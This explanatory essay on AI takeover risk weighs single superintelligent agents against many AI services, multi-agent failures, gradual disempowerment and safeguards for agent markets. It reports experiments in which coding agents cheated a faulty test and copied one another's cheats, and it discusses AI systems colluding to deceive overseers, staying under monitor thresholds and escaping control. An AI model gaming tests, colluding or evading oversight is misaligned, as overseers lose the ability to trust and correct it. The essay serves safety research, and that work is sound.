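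One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, defines this as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Christiano argued in the same guide that a small project was unlikely to get one, because a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a project with a $100 billion budget would need only a hundredfold increase.

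One reader objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce everyone, since controlling the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough. Christiano answered that governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs. His answer depends on governments noticing in time, and he accepted that a very fast and unexpected jump in ability could give one project a decisive advantage.

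### From broad goals to dominance

In the usual argument about a dominant agent, the agent has broad and lasting goals, which give it reasons to gain resources and protect itself. It gets far ahead of its rivals, and then nobody outside can stop it.

The first two steps rest on two claims in Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different goals call for the same subgoals. An agent trying to cure kidney disease and one trying to prove theorems would both benefit from more computers, and neither would succeed if someone switched it off. An agent could therefore seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

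The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the second claim by asking which choices an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to make. The agent favoured choices that left less to chance and preserved its current desires, which fits part of Bostrom's account. But Gallow found no reason to think it more likely than not that the agent would seek resources or its own survival. A critic replied that his models included nothing like gathering resources, which is useful because it improves an agent's later position. This objection seems fair. Random desires are also a poor guide to systems that developers train for particular purposes, so neither side has settled what real systems would do.

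Drexler accepts both of Bostrom's claims but thinks people apply the second too widely. The second covers only goals of indefinite scope and duration, and by the orthogonality thesis a superintelligent system could have a goal limited in both. The limits have to apply to the resources and time the system uses, not just to the goal's subject. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, remarking that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A system told to find the best move it can in a minute on one computer would have no reason to do that.

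| Step | Does it need a unified will? | What could supply it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, lasting goals | Yes, if the goals are the AI's own | An owner with broad goals |
| Gaining resources and resisting interference | No | A long project, or an owner who orders it |
| A lead over rivals | No | Fast progress that doesn't leak |
| No outside check | No | Weak governments, or defences that nobody built in time |

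A company with obedient AI services and a large lead could dominate the world without any AI that had a will of its own. Grace also points out that all the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different people might control different copies.

A unified will matters most in deciding whether to use a lead. Bostrom expects a superintelligence with a decisive advantage to be more likely than a human group to form a singleton. One reader of Grace's guide illustrated this with the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. If an attack had offered an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, the country would probably have refused. An agent that maximised expected utility and assigned zero value to destruction would accept the gamble if it valued ruling the world more than twice as highly as leaving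 things alone. A human group also contains people who may refuse to take part.

### Why many services might be safer

Drexler's case for many specialised systems begins with bounded tasks, such as translating a sentence. If superintelligence consists of services that do such tasks, no service has a goal that calls for taking over the world.

Services can also check one another. In Drexler's open agency, any of the critics could expose a deception. Some alignment researchers reply that very intelligent systems would collude to deceive people. Drexler thinks developers could prevent this by using many systems with different training, information and roles, so that collusion would fail if even one system did not take part.

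Suppose ten critics examine a harmful plan, and each has a 50% chance of keeping quiet about it. All ten will keep quiet about once in 1,000 times if they decide independently, but half the time if they are copies that always decide alike. Adding critics therefore lowers the risk only to the extent that their judgments differ.

Drexler also distinguishes a capability that is enormous by present standards from a strategic advantage, which depends on what everyone else has. An AI that could break into any computer used in 2019 would have no special power in a world where AI services had already secured computers against such attacks. He suggests using these services to prepare for hostile agents before anyone builds such agents. The services would simulate attacks, design defences with a wide margin of safety, and watch for dangerous physical preparations and block them.

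This plan could lead towards a singleton. An agency that ran these defences everywhere and that nobody could challenge would come close to Bostrom's definition, even if it left people and their AI systems to pursue their own aims. Drexler wants the defences to be impartial and acknowledges that this raises constitutional questions he doesn't answer.

### What could still go wrong with services

Drexler himself lists several dangers of AI services:

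- People could use them to build autonomous agents with open-ended goals.
- Criminals and hostile governments could use them to do more harm than they can now.
- Services that are useful to some people could threaten other people's jobs, privacy or military security.
- Some services could please the people they harm, as addictive games do.
- Services connected to one another could start to behave like a dangerous agent, though nobody designed them to.

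The first danger considerably weakens the case for services. People with superintelligent services could build the single agent that Drexler hopes to avoid, and Wei Dai's example of sending an AI's plans straight to machines suggests that doing so might not be difficult. Drexler expects the same services to help people control such agents, but whether that help would come in time depends on who uses the services first.

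A badly chosen reward could also turn an ordinary commercial product into a threat. Drexler imagines an internet-connected learning system that is rewarded for the net flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall, then crash the power grid the company depends on. Its goal is very simple, but nobody has limited what it may do or when it should stop.

Misuse is the clearest example of a risk that doesn't require the AI to have a unified will. Making AI services more obedient gives no protection against a user who wants their help making a poison. Drexler's report suggests that managing what AI systems choose to do may be fairly easy, which would leave human misuse as the harder problem.

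Services that share a base model may also fail together. Suppose a hundred hospitals choose doses with differently named systems, all built on one model that misunderstands how a blood-pressure drug affects the liver. The systems would appear independent, but they would all make the same mistake with the same kinds of patients.

### Are corporations a reassuring example?

Grace tested the argument for an AI catastrophe by applying it to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from human welfare and can do far more than any individual. The argument would then imply that corporations will take control of the future away from people. Corporations do cause real harm, but few people expect them to end civilisation.

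Grace expected the reply that corporations are made of people, or that they aren't intelligent or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She argued that if this is how they differ from AI systems, people making the case against AI have to say so and show that AI systems lack the same limits.

Critics of comparing a superintelligence to a company point to differences between AI systems and employees. Employees want different things, and this gets worse as a company adds layers of management. They can also refuse to do something terrible or tell journalists about it, so a big company can rarely keep a big conspiracy secret. AI systems might think much faster than employees, copy themselves and share knowledge directly. If the copies also had the same goals, they would have no reason to refuse or to talk to journalists.

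These are good reasons why one AI, or many copies with a common goal, could be more dangerous than a corporation. They apply less to a collection of agents with different owners, which would have some of the disagreements that a corporation has, so the comparison is more reassuring about many agents than about one. The comparison also suggests that a corporation could become more dangerous as it replaces its staff with AI, because it would lose the people who might have refused.

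### Harm that nobody intends

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with compatible goals may fail to coordinate. Agents with different goals may end up in damaging conflict. Agents may also cooperate when people need them to compete, as pricing programs do when they keep prices high.

Even simple programs can interact badly. Suppose two suppliers sell the same laboratory chemical. One supplier's program always sets its price 1% below the other's, to attract customers. The second supplier has a better reputation, so its program always sets its price 30% above the first's. Each round of changes multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3, or about 1.29. After 20 rounds, a chemical that cost £100 costs about £15,500. Both programs work as their owners intended, so testing either one alone would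 reveal no fault.

It can also be hard to say who is responsible. In the kidney-disease search, one agent might summarise the hospital records, another design the trial and a third recruit the patients. Suppose the summary mentions the danger of the blood-pressure drug in a footnote, the designer leaves the footnote out, and the recruiter enrols patients who take the drug. Each agent may have followed its own instructions. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". They suggest company law as a partial answer, because a court can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee was at fault. But a loose network of agents may not have a firm that a court could hold liable.

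*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower danger. Economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over most of these roles, those institutions will have less reason to serve people. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages benefits from having healthy, educated workers, but one funded by taxes on automated firms can neglect them.

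Each decision to replace a person with AI may be sensible by itself. A firm that keeps slower human managers could lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that protects human jobs could fall behind its neighbours. These changes can also reinforce one another, for example when automated firms use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, even if no AI ever tried to take power.

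People would still have votes, property and legal protection for much of this time, so the outcome isn't inevitable. The argument is also a forecast based on how institutions have behaved, and no one has measured how strongly governments would resist. But it shows that avoiding a unified will isn't enough to keep people in control. A good singleton might help by preventing harmful competition, which Bostrom lists among its advantages.

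### How cheating spread among agents

The best evidence on whether AI agents can act as independent checks comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with designs and predictions registered in advance, on six commercial models. The experiments used about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked, and four-fifths of these were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

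Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. A cheating agent might write code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed everyone's code and labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a statement in the instructions that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

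Those figures show how misleading it can be to multiply individual failure rates. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, all three cheat about once in 2,900 cases. But suppose the first cheats 7% of the time, and the other two see its accepted code and each copy the cheat 94% of the time. All three then cheat in 6.2% of cases, about 180 times as often.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

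The agents may have treated the accepted label as permission, or they may have learned a method that worked. Vaid found evidence for both. In one experiment, an AI reviewer using the same model as the workers approved only one of 172 cheats. But 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, even though nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected".

The reviewer was therefore a good check on finished work, although it shared a model with the agents it checked. The workers were poor checks on one another because they could see and copy each other's work. To keep agents' opinions independent, developers have to control what the agents see as well as how many there are.

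The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

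Similar behaviour has appeared outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes mathematics agents that shared a library of accepted proofs. One agent found a way to get fraudulent proofs past the proof checker, and others came across them while looking for useful techniques. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that seem to have picked up bad behaviour from a message board, but cautions that they may have found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

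### Safeguards for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want to make patchwork AGI safer by controlling how its agents interact. They propose four layers of protection and hope the layers will fail for different reasons, so that one can catch what another misses.

The first layer is the design of the market. Agents would work in a controlled environment with limited access to the internet, banks and other outside systems. Each agent would have a permanent record of its actions and an identity it couldn't forge, linked to a legal owner. Agents would pay a fee for burdening others, for instance by filling a shared database with text it already contained. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading if activity rose suddenly.

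Agents would also put down a deposit before doing risky work. Suppose an agent can save £20,000 by skipping a safety check but would lose a £100,000 deposit if caught. Skipping the check pays only if the chance of detection is below 20%. The deposit therefore works only if monitoring is good and the agent or its owner cares about the money.

The second layer sets minimum standards for individual agents, such as allowing authorised people to interrupt them. The third consists of human and automated monitoring, deliberate attacks to find weaknesses, and tools for tracing what went wrong. Monitors would keep some warning thresholds secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. The fourth is external regulation, with legal liability, insurance and limits on how much computing power any group of agents can accumulate.

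Aligning a single system is difficult when people can't fully understand what happens inside it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a market of agents may be easier to govern because overseers can see the messages and payments between them. Overseers can also restrict one agent without shutting down the others. But a single system is easier to test before release.

The market rules don't remove the need to align individual agents, which is part of the second layer. They also create problems that a single system wouldn't have. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, but a dangerous agent could escape through any connection to that world. People would have to approve important actions, and a large market could produce far more of these than they could review. Some central body also has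 to run the identities, records and circuit breakers. Anyone who took control of that body, including a group of agents, could switch the safeguards off or use them against others.

Tomašev and colleagues report no tests of this system, and they say that many of its parts still need development. Vaid's experiments provide some evidence about small versions of a few parts:

| What agents saw in the shared record or team chat | Share who cheated |
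|---|---|
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An unlabelled cheat | 76% |
| An unlabelled cheat and one warning from an honest agent | 15% |
| An unlabelled cheat and two warnings | 3% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning | 82% |

The figures come from several experiments, so only some rows are directly comparable. Warnings worked very well before the system accepted a cheat but much less well afterwards, and the audit helped only partly. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. These experiments lasted a few rounds and involved no money, so they don't show whether deposits, fees or circuit breakers would restrain agents trading with one another for months.
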